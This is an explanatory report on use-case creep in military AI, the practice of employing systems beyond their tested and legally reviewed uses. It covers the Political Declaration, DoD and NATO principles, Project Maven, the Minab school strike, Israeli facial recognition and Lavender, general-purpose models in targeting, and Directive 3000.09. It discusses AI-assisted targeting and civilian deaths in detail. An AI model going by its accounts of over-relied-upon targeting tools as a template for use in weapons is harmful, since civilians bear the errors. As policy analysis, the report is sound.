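# Use-Case Creep in Military AI: Systems Employed Beyond Their Defined Uses

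## What "explicit, well-defined uses" means and which rules ask for it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort surveillance video, plan supply runs, suggest targets and steer weapons. Engineers build and test each system for some purpose, and a careful programme records its defined use, a written statement of the task, setting, users and limits. Use-case creep means using a system outside its defined use without a new decision, a new test and, where the law requires one, a new legal review.

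In a hypothetical example, a company builds a tool that marks vehicles in drone video. An army tests it over open desert, where it finds nearly every truck, and analysts treat each mark as a reason to look at the footage. A year later the army is fighting in a city, and an officer asks whether the tool can pick out people. After a change of settings it more or less can, and soon the people it marks are going straight onto a list of possible targets. The desert tests measured how often the tool missed a truck or mistook a boulder for one, but not how often it mistakes a man carrying a pipe for a man carrying a rocket launcher.

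That story mixes three forms of creep, and each can occur alone. The tool got a new task (people instead of vehicles). It moved from desert to streets full of civilians, a very different setting and population. The staff also came to rely more heavily on the same output. A mark that once sent an analyst to check the footage now moves somebody closer to being targeted in a strike. Heavier reliance is probably the easiest form to miss because it requires no change to the software. Widening a system's use is not wrong in itself. If the army stops, decides that it wants the tool for city work, tests it there and has its lawyers review the result, the tool has a second defined use.

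The tool in the example is a decision-support system, software that gives people analysis or recommendations but does not itself apply force. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks and was not built for one defined use, so any rule that starts from a system's intended use is hard to apply to it.

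### The Political Declaration

The most widely endorsed statement of such a rule is in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding text that the United States developed and finalized in November 2023. Under measure H, states should ensure that their military AI has "explicit, well-defined uses" and that its designers engineer it to fulfil them. Under measure I, they should ensure "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" of its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life cycle. If a system keeps learning in service, states should also check that its critical safety features have not degraded.

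The reasoning behind these two measures comes from a commentary by two Pentagon officials, one of whom, Shawn Steene, worked on the text. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) argues that the vaguer the use, the greater the chance that a system will have functions or produce outcomes that nobody intended, and that a well-defined use is easier to test. In the invented case, a tester who knows that the tool's job is to find trucks in the desert can collect desert footage, count the misses and set a pass mark. If the stated use were only to "support intelligence analysis", the tester would not know what footage to collect.

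Steene and Jenks also insist that "military AI capabilities" covers more than weapons. The phrase includes decision-support systems, intelligence processing, recruiting and payroll. Measure H therefore applies to the truck-finding tool, even though the tool is not a weapon.

Several other measures support the rule, but they leave some gaps. Measure B calls for "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews". In a legal review, a state checks whether it can lawfully use a weapon or method of warfare, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to conduct one. Measure G, which bears most directly on heavier reliance, calls for training so that the people who use a system or approve its use understand its limits and resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. Measure J calls for safeguards such as the ability to switch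 off a system that shows "unintended behavior". It does not obviously cover an army using a system for the wrong job, because the system may still be behaving exactly as its designers intended.

Measure C, on oversight by senior officials, has a similar gap. Steene and Jenks note that it covers development and deployment but not use. Their example is the senior reviews that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires before development and again before fielding. The measures on law, care and training cover use. So if a system's purpose widens after fielding, the Declaration does not call for another senior review.

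Comparing the final text with an earlier version from February 2023 helps show which parts the drafters wanted to keep. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the earlier measures. The defined-use sentence is identical in both versions, but much of the text around it became softer. In February, states were to take "effective steps" so that AI "will only be used" consistently with international law. By November, the steps were "appropriate" and the word "only" was gone. In February, states were also to build in the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system, which the final text lists as one example of a safeguard. The drafters dropped a measure on human control over nuclear weapons decisions and a line about applying the practices to exports. The export line was relevant to creep because a foreign buyer with different terrain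 and enemies is almost by definition a new setting. The final version did add a warning about automation bias.

### Where the wording comes from

In writing measure H, the United States drew on five ethical principles for AI that the Department of Defense adopted in February 2020, after its advisory Defense Innovation Board had spent 15 months consulting experts and the public. The department's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, states under "Reliable" that its AI "will have explicit, well-defined uses", with testing and assurance "within those defined uses across their entire life-cycles". Under "Governable", the department promises to design AI to fulfil its intended functions and to keep the ability to switch it off.

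Measure H combines the openings of the Pentagon's "Reliable" and "Governable" principles, and measures I and J cover the rest. The measures make two small changes to the wording. They replace "will" with "should", and they describe the testing as "appropriate and rigorous", which Steene and Jenks explain lets the testing effort increase with the harm a failure could cause.

NATO had adopted its own version in 2021, as part of its first AI strategy. Its "Reliability" principle has "use cases" where the Pentagon has "uses", and "robustness" where the Pentagon has "effectiveness". It also says that testing may run through "established NATO and/or national certification procedures", which at least suggests a role for someone outside the project team. In the "Governability" principle, the allies commit themselves to AI applications that "will be developed and used according to their intended functions".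 The Pentagon's sentence covers only design, while the words "and used" extend NATO's commitment to the people who operate the system. Of the texts from 2020 to 2023, this one comes closest to saying explicitly that an army should not use a truck-finding system to find pedestrians.

When NATO revised the strategy in 2024, it kept the six principles by name but did not restate the defined-use wording. The revision contrasts narrow AI, "designed to perform specific tasks", with foundation models, "which are multi-purpose", but does not explain how a multi-purpose model gets a well-defined use case. One workable answer is to define the use of each application rather than of the model. For example, an application could be defined as a specific model used with specified data by specified users to summarise maintenance reports. The 2021 principles refer to "AI applications", so the allies could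 read them this way, but the revised strategy does not state this explicitly.

### What the texts leave out

None of these documents specifies how narrowly a use must be defined. "Marking vehicles in daytime drone video over open desert" is a defined use, and "analysing imagery" arguably is too. The broader the definition, the less counts as creep. If a definition were as broad as the Pentagon's "any lawful use" contract clause, which lets the Pentagon use a supplier's AI for every lawful purpose, almost nothing would fall outside it.

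They also do not specify what must happen when the use changes. Measure I calls for testing throughout a system's life, but only within its defined uses, so the army in the invented case could re-test its tool on desert trucks every year and pass every time. The Declaration does not specify which changes should count as a new use (such as new terrain, a new kind of target or new users), who must approve them, or whether the force should stop using the system in the meantime.

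Enforcement is left to the states. Those that endorse the Declaration promise to implement its measures, make their commitment public and "release appropriate information" about what they have done. The Declaration provides for no inspectors or penalties. NATO describes its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board as a forum for the allies and a focal point for putting the principles into practice, which falls short of the power to order a member's air force to stop using a system.

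There is a serious case for writing the rule this loosely. A text that covers both payroll software and missiles cannot sensibly require the same narrowness for both. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a legal note from the American Society of International Law, says the Declaration's non-binding form gives militaries flexibility, and quotes State Department official Bonnie Jenkins describing the American approach as one of "responsible speed". Commanders face situations that no programme office foresaw, and they would quickly stop supporting a rule that required months of approval for each new location. Loose wording is also easier to sign. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, presents the Declaration as a blueprint for a growing consensus and lists Britain, Japan, Singapore, Libya and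 the Dominican Republic among those that joined.

Critics think the Declaration gives up too much. The same legal note quotes an official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots who called the February version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The official was objecting to the lack of a treaty on autonomous weapons, not to the defined-use wording. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) is more relevant. It faults the Declaration and similar texts for "high-level and abstract language" about responsibility, which risks obscuring states' existing legal duties. It also argues that militaries now adopt AI faster than they can test it, so they end up testing it on the battlefield.

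The argument from flexibility explains why there is no single standard for how narrowly a use must be defined. It is a much weaker explanation of why the Declaration does not call on a state to record that a use has changed and decide again. Doing so would take little effort, and each state could still define its uses as broadly as it liked.

### Where the rule stands at the end of 2026

Support for the Declaration grew quickly at first. Thirty-two states had endorsed it on 1 November 2023, and Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported 47 later that month. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) put the number at 54 by March 2024, a count that is now nearly three years old. The two-day plenary drew 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsing states planned three working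 groups there.

The Trump administration has been cooler towards this kind of diplomacy, most clearly at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), 40 of the 85 states that attended had endorsed the outcome document by 26 February. More than 60 states endorsed the 2024 document, and more than 50 endorsed the 2023 one. The United States endorsed both earlier documents, but neither it nor China endorsed this one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* adds that both countries sent substantially smaller delegations than in 2024.

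Delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) attributed some of the hesitation to strained relations between Washington and its European allies, so this should not be read as a vote on defined uses. Declining to sign a new document also doesn't withdraw a country from an old one. The U.S. Department of Defense still has its 2020 principles online, under a banner that places the page in a "historical collection" and notes that some of the information may be out of date, but the banner contains no notice that the principles have been rescinded.

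The summit's text, *Pathways to Action*, took up the rule and tightened it in one respect. In paragraph 15, the REAIM states say that testing should include associating systems with "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated". Measure H calls for a defined use and measure I for testing within it, while this wording ties the system to uses that have already been tested. Paragraph 14 invites states to consider risk assessments before deployment and to update them regularly as systems and "operational environments" evolve, which partly addresses what should happen when the setting changes. Both paragraphs are recommendations, and the country that first wrote the defined-use rule has not endorsed them.

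The United Nations addressed the subject through two processes in 2026. One was a set of informal exchanges on military AI in general, which the General Assembly had called for and which were to take place in Geneva in June. Human Rights Watch pressed for common good practices on testing, legal reviews and auditing in its briefing for the exchanges.

The other track, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, dealt only with autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the convention's expert group worked from, characterizes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The closest idea to a defined use in the group's drafts is "context of use". Stop Killer Robots, commenting on a draft of March 2026, welcomed a paragraph on adequately understanding a system's effects in that context. Such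 a provision would apply to the move from desert to city, but a state could meet a duty to understand effects without ever writing down what the weapon is for.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair told a United Nations (2026) preparatory meeting. In November the convention's review conference failed to open treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and that the states settled on a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. In August, responding to the group's July draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called the characterization of these weapons the foundation for every provision that follows. If an eventual instrument keeps that characterization, it will cover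 weapons that engage targets themselves but not a decision-support tool that only marks trucks or people.

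## How military AI systems come to be used for new purposes

### A new task: Project Maven

The best-documented example of a military AI system being put to new uses began much like the truck-finding tool. In April 2017 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, founded a small team called Project Maven. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he first tasked the team with providing software to help analysts work through drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. The algorithms were to detect and classify objects and alert an analyst. They reached the field within months, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, while most defence programmes take years.

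By 2026 the name Maven referred to a much larger system, the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone and sensor feeds, commercial data and social media posts. Its lead contractor is the data company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons for attacking them. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the military was also reportedly using AI in Iran to evaluate whether its targeting was legal.

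Work had planned for some of this growth. Once the drone video project succeeded, his team was to bring similar technology into "other defense intelligence mission areas", and Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges* describes a second phase that would "expand its scope". He also involved lawyers from the start by including the Pentagon's general counsel's office in a steering group. But the memo covers only intelligence and does not mention recommending what to strike, or with which weapon. Firstpost's *Google is working with Pentagon to help it identify objects* reported that Google, an early contractor, said its part in the project was not related to combat use. A defender of the programme could answer that Work wanted "actionable intelligence", and that the actions could include striking a target.

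Software built to detect objects can come to be used for planning attacks without anyone altering the detector. Suppose the software draws a box around a truck. If the box has coordinates and a time, and appears on a map next to intercepted phone calls, an analyst can propose the truck as a target without leaving the screen. If the map also shows nearby aircraft, the software can suggest which one should attack. The programme kept its name while developers built new software on top of the detector's output, so it is slightly misleading to describe it as one system that changed jobs.

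If the Pentagon tested and legally reviewed Maven again when it moved into targeting, it has not published the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the move was use-case creep or a properly approved extension.

### The Minab school strike

Maven's largest known test in war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026).

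One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites Iranian state media for a count of 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

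An unnamed US official told Michigan Public (2026) that the military opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. A United Nations mission, reporting separately, counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

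What is publicly known about the cause comes from officials speaking to reporters, mostly without giving their names:

- **Old intelligence.** Years earlier an analyst had noticed changes at the site, but the note was missed and the relevant systems did not share data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this from the Los Angeles Times.
- **Ignored warnings.** Three sources told CNN that the target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency", The New Arab reports.
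- **Over-reliance on AI.** Officials involved in the Pentagon review described this to Bloomberg as one of several preventable failures, according to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

Others reject the emphasis on AI. Former military officials and people familiar with the operation told Semafor in March that humans were to blame, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would not rule out over-reliance on AI, because automation bias affects human decisions.

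None of this shows that use-case creep was the cause. Recommending targets was already part of Maven's ordinary work by February 2026. Stale data can ruin a system's output within its defined use as easily as outside it. If CNN's sources are right, the software prompted the check that people skipped. Over-reliance comes closest to creep, but to call it that, one would need to know how much checking Maven's defined use required and how much the staff did, neither of which is public.

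### A new population: facial recognition in Gaza

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli military intelligence began using facial recognition to look for the hostages taken into Gaza. The main account, Sheera Frenkel's *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (New York Times, March 2024), draws on Israeli intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers. They told Frenkel that as the ground invasion went on, the military increasingly used the programme on Palestinians to pick out those with suspected ties to Hamas. It set up cameras at checkpoints along the roads people were using to flee south.

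The technical change was small, because a face-matching program compares a face with a list of stored faces in the same way whether the list holds hostages or suspects. But while a false match in a hostage search wastes an analyst's time on the wrong video clip, one at a checkpoint may lead soldiers to detain the wrong person. The Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha, who said he had no ties to Hamas, told Frenkel that soldiers pulled him out of a crowd, interrogated him, and held him for two days. The Brennan Center, citing Frenkel's article, says that facial recognition errors contributed to wrongful arrests and interrogations.

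The number of false matches also depends on how many people are scanned. Suppose the program wrongly matches one face in a thousand. If 10,000 people walk past the camera in a day, it will flag about ten innocent people, even if there are no suspects in the crowd.

Frenkel identifies the intelligence units that ran the programme but not an official who approved its new purpose, and no new test or legal review is publicly known. The military declined to discuss the programme in detail but said that it carries out necessary security operations while trying to minimize harm to uninvolved people. The outline of this case therefore rests largely on one newspaper's sources.

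### Heavier reliance: Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli military database that, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, rates residents of Gaza by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham's *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, published by +972 Magazine in April 2024, relies on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the army had used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool before the war, but that it became a main source of human targets once the war began. The task and the territory stayed the same, but staff did less to check a name before acting on it. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

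According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's picks about two weeks into the war and found that about 90 percent were correctly linked to the armed groups. The sources said the army then gave officers sweeping approval to use the lists, and that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. If the 10 percent error rate held across a list of that size, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake.

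Staff therefore did not drift into this use unnoticed. The weakness was that the sample tested whether Lavender was right about a person's affiliation, which is useful to know when an analyst will investigate further. It did not test how often the whole process, with 20 seconds of human checking, would end in a strike on the wrong person. The sources also said that the number of people marked depended on where the army set the threshold, and a sample drawn at one threshold is weak evidence of the error rate at a lower one.

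The Israeli military disputes the core of this account. It told reporters that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides therefore accept that the database exists and that analysts consult it, but they disagree about how much analysts rely on it. An outsider cannot settle that by inspecting the software. The Brennan Center notes that media investigations found the military did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets in Gaza, partly because analysts were under immense pressure to approve them quickly.

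### No defined use at the start: general-purpose models

Maven's first algorithms could only do what they were trained to do. A program trained to recognize trucks can't answer questions about the laws of war, however a user phrases the request. Engineers need new data, money and time to make it do something else, and someone will probably ask why they need them.

A large language model is not technically limited to one task. A logistics officer can use the same software and login to summarize maintenance reports on Monday and to ask which of two villages is sheltering fighters on Tuesday, and the model will probably give a fluent answer both times. If nobody wrote down what the model was for, the second request doesn't cross a written limit either. In that case it isn't use-case creep by the strict definition, which requires a defined use.

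In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a website that gave the Pentagon's entire workforce of roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to such models. The site started with Google's Gemini, and the department later announced it was adding xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Suggested uses ranged from research and formatting documents to analysing video and imagery. The department cleared the site for sensitive but unclassified information, which limits the data people may enter but not the decisions they may base on the answers.

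Anthropic's model Claude was used inside Maven, but accounts of its role differ. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. The Brennan Center says that the military also used Claude to simulate battlefield scenarios and reportedly used it in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The first two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since a "point of interest" becomes a target when somebody decides to strike it. If officers accept most of the points they see, identifying points of interest is little different in practice from suggesting targets.

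Claude's role in the Minab strike, if it had one, is unknown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know, The Next Web reported. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, concluded that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target.

The model inside a targeting platform can also change. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports that after the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic, Palantir's technology chief said the department had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact. Claude was also not the only general-purpose model used in the war. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, reports that the US government, defending an Elon Musk data centre in court, said it had used his AI,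 Grok, to enable strikes on Iran.

### Why uses widen

In all the wartime cases, people were acting with urgency. Israel began using facial recognition within weeks of a massacre and a mass kidnapping, and the officers who reportedly skipped the warnings before Minab were preparing the opening day of a war. People in that position can be expected to use whatever tools they have.

An army can also reuse a system with almost no effort, by loading a new list of faces or typing a new prompt, while testing the new use takes staff and data that are scarce in a war. Shared platforms make reuse even easier. Once drone video, satellite images and phone records are in one place, a new use may need only a new search. It once needed a new contract, which would have given somebody a reason to ask questions.

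Reliance on an AI system can grow without anyone choosing it. Suppose ten teams review proposed targets around the clock, for a total of 240 team-hours a day. They can spend almost half an hour on each target if there are 500 a day, about 14 minutes if there are 1,000, and less than three minutes if there are 5,000. As the number rises, the teams depend far more on the software, even though neither the software nor the rule that a human must approve every target has changed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, described similar pressure to O'Connor, saying that operators have so little time to review the intelligence that mistakes will follow.

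Finally, many of these steps are too small to require formal approval. Adding a data source or sorting a list by priority looks like maintenance. Someone who compared the first version with the latest would see a different system, but usually nobody is assigned to make that comparison.

### Telling a useful extension from creep

Many extensions are deliberate and beneficial. The Washington Institute reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of the US Air Force's special operations command, credits AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This makes aircrews safer. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that after Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, which might catch another out-of-date file. An army that never reused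 software would lose these benefits, and would have had to search for the hostages without facial recognition.

A simple way to distinguish use-case creep from a properly approved change is to compare a one-sentence description of what the system does today with the one that applied when it was last tested. The description should include who uses the system, where, and how much they check before acting. If the two differ, a new decision, a new test and any required legal review should have taken place in between. Someone with the authority to refuse should have made the decision, and the test should have covered the new use as people actually practise it. A change that skipped these steps fails the check, even if it has been useful.

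On the public evidence, the hostage-search programme fails this test, though unpublished approvals may exist. Maven's early spread to other intelligence tasks, which Work ordered in writing, passes, but its move into targeting can't be judged. If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender had a decision and some testing, but the testing did not cover the new way of working. GenAI.mil fails because nobody could write the first sentence needed for the comparison when three million people may use the tool for almost anything.

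Commanders would not have to wait months for a new use to be reviewed while hostages are missing. The Lavender check reportedly took place within about two weeks of the outbreak of war, and a better-designed one, which followed a sample of names through the whole process, need not have taken much longer. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, would add a check after operations. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", because a military that does not assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

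## Why tests and legal reviews do not carry over to a new use

Tests before fielding mostly don't show commanders how a system would perform in a new job, which makes checks after an operation more important. Testers measure an error rate on particular data under particular conditions, but how far an officer should trust the output also depends on the place where the army uses the system.

### What happens to an error rate

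In an invented example, a classifier identifies military vehicles. In testing, it catches 95% of true targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. An army first uses it on a road near the front, where 10% of the traffic is military. Out of 100,000 vehicles, the software flags 9,500 of the 10,000 targets and 900 of the 90,000 others. So 9,500 of its 10,400 flags, or about 91%, are correct.

The army then moves the classifier to a city where only 0.1% of the vehicles are military. Out of 100,000 vehicles, 100 are targets, and the software flags 95 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 others. Now 95 of its 1,094 flags are right, or about 9%. Nobody has touched the code, and both of the tested error rates still hold. If p is the share of true targets among the vehicles screened, then:

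share of flags that are right = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.01(1 − p))

An officer who trusts the software in the city as much as he did on the road, where he learned that it was right nine times out of ten, will be wrong roughly ten times out of eleven.

The error rates would probably also get worse, because city traffic includes buses, delivery vans and fire engines that the testers may never have shown the software. If the rate of false flags rose from 1% to 3%, only about 3% of the flags would be right.

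The new test would also have to be larger than the old one. For about half of the city flags to be right, the false-flag rate would have to fall to roughly one in a thousand. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, testers would need to run about 3,000 civilian vehicles past the software without a false flag to be 95% confident of a rate that low. They would have needed only about 300 to confirm the original 1% rate.

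Test conditions also include some that are easy to overlook, such as how long a machine has been switched on. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot was automated but did not use AI. In a 1992 report, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office traced the failure to the system's clock. The clock counted tenths of a second, which have no exact binary form, so the software lost about a ten-millionth of a second at every tick, and the error grew the longer the system ran.

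The clock error hardly mattered over a few hours, and the designers had expected the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, and the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. The Israelis had already told the Army that accuracy fell after eight hours of continuous running. The Army had written a fix, but it reached Dhahran the day after the strike.

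A change of users can matter as much as a change of setting. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to work through medical scenarios with either one of three language models or whatever help they would normally use. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

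Diagnosing an illness at home is very different from choosing targets, so the study's numbers don't measure how any military system performs, but its design is still relevant. A test of the model alone was a poor guide to what a person would decide with its help, and the reported spot check of Lavender's list had a similar weakness.

### What a legal review examines

When a state that is party to Additional Protocol I studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

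Legal reviewers cannot consider every possible use of a weapon, so they assess its normal or expected use. *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, Lieber Institute, 2025) says that reviewers must fully understand the capability and be able to foresee its effects in that use. Their legal conclusion therefore depends on the tests. For example, if they decided that a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians because it wrongly flagged 1% of civilian vehicles on a rural road, their conclusion does not cover using it in a city.

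The treaty does not specify when a change makes a weapon "new". Under the ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews, states should review an existing weapon again if they modify it in a way that alters its function. Pentagon policy also requires a legal review of purchases and of any intended "modification". Both rules work well when engineers change something, but they are harder to apply when the software stays the same and the army uses it for something else. A lawyer who is told about the new use could treat it as a new method of warfare, since "method" refers to how a force uses its weapons.

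Decision-support systems often receive no legal review because they may not count as weapons. Goussac and Liivoja point out that some military AI, such as a weapon that selects its own targets, clearly fits the treaty's categories, while other applications, such as a surveillance vessel that inflicts no physical harm, do not. A state that reads Article 36 narrowly could conclude that a program that only marks locations on a map needs no review, even if officers order strikes on most of those locations.

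Goussac and Liivoja think this reading too legalistic. They favour a "functional approach", in which a state asks whether international law regulates anything the system does. Under it, the truck-finding tool might need little scrutiny while analysts use it to decide which footage to watch. Once its output puts people on a target list, the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and on taking precautions before an attack clearly apply to what it does, so the new use would need a review even though the program is the same. But armies use a great deal of software, and a legal office that had to examine all of it would have less time for the programs that can get people killed.

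Developers update AI systems so often that, as Goussac and Liivoja observe, acquiring one can be more like buying a service than buying goods. A single legal review at the time of purchase is poorly suited to a system that keeps changing. Testers and lawyers could instead reassess the system at set points and whenever its task or setting changes. Goussac and Liivoja make a more limited recommendation, urging states to build legal reviews systematically into their accelerated procurement.

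One objection is that forces in combat can't stop for new tests and legal reviews. If an enemy starts hiding trucks under a new kind of netting, a classifier may become useless within days, and a unit that waits three weeks for a legal opinion may lose people. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes a broader complaint, blaming earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption".

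This is a good argument against repeating a whole review after every update, but a weaker one against a short check of what has changed. Retraining the classifier to recognize targets under netting doesn't change the targets or the location, so the lawyers' earlier reasoning largely stands and the testers mainly need to measure the error rates again. Adding people to the target list changes the legal question, so the earlier legal review doesn't cover the new use, even when the situation is urgent.

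### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) explains in some detail when a changed weapon must be re-examined, at least for the weapons it covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. It requires testing for every weapon within its scope and, for some, an additional review by senior officials.

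The testing duties apply to autonomous weapon systems and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Testing must be realistic and allow for an enemy who adapts. It should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off or ask the operator.

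After a weapon passes its initial operational testing, later changes require new tests to confirm that its critical safety features still work. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or "operational environment" that call for more testing. A move from desert to city could therefore lead to a new test even if the software has not changed. This goes beyond measure I of the Political Declaration.

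The senior review has two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must approve it.

At the first stage, the officials check, among other things, that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The lawyers must finish a preliminary review by this stage and a full review by the second. Before fielding, the officials must also verify that someone is monitoring for changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures.

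Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones are also exempt if they engage only equipment, not people. These exemptions depend on how the military intends to use the weapon, so a change of use can end them. For example, an automatic gun that shoots down incoming drones would lose its exemption if a base commander wanted to use it against people at the perimeter fence. The directive forbids commanders to make such a change without specific approval.

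A variant of an autonomous weapon that has already passed the senior review must go through both stages again if it differs substantially from the original in any of five respects. Suppose engineers build the truck-finding software into an armed drone that attacks on its own, and officials approve it for use against military trucks in open desert. The table applies the five triggers to this hypothetical drone.

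| What differs from the approved version | Example |
|---|---|
| System algorithms | Engineers replace the detection model with a new one |
| Intended missions | The drone escorts convoys instead of attacking supply lines |
| Intended operational environments | It flies over a city |
| Intended target sets | It attacks people as well as trucks |
| Expected enemy countermeasures | The enemy uses decoys that the testers never tried |

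The directive does not define "substantially". It adds only that the difference must be large enough "to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". If the original approval covered "military vehicles in arid terrain", use in a desert town might fall within that scope, so defining a system's use vaguely weakens this safeguard too.

It is also unclear whether these triggers apply to an unmodified drone. They cover "modified versions" and "variants", and the same drone flown over a different place is arguably neither. Another paragraph fills much of this gap by requiring combatant commanders to use these weapons in a manner "consistent with their design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine" and approval. This comes close to a direct ban on use-case creep, and it binds the people who run operations, whereas measure H addresses the states that endorse the Declaration.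 But the paragraph does not explain how a commander should find out what the testers covered, or whom to ask when in doubt.

The five triggers do not include heavier reliance on a system. An operator who supervised two drones last year and supervises twenty this year has far less time to stop a bad attack, even though the algorithm, mission, environment, targets and countermeasures may all be the same. The duty to monitor changes in "use" might cover this.

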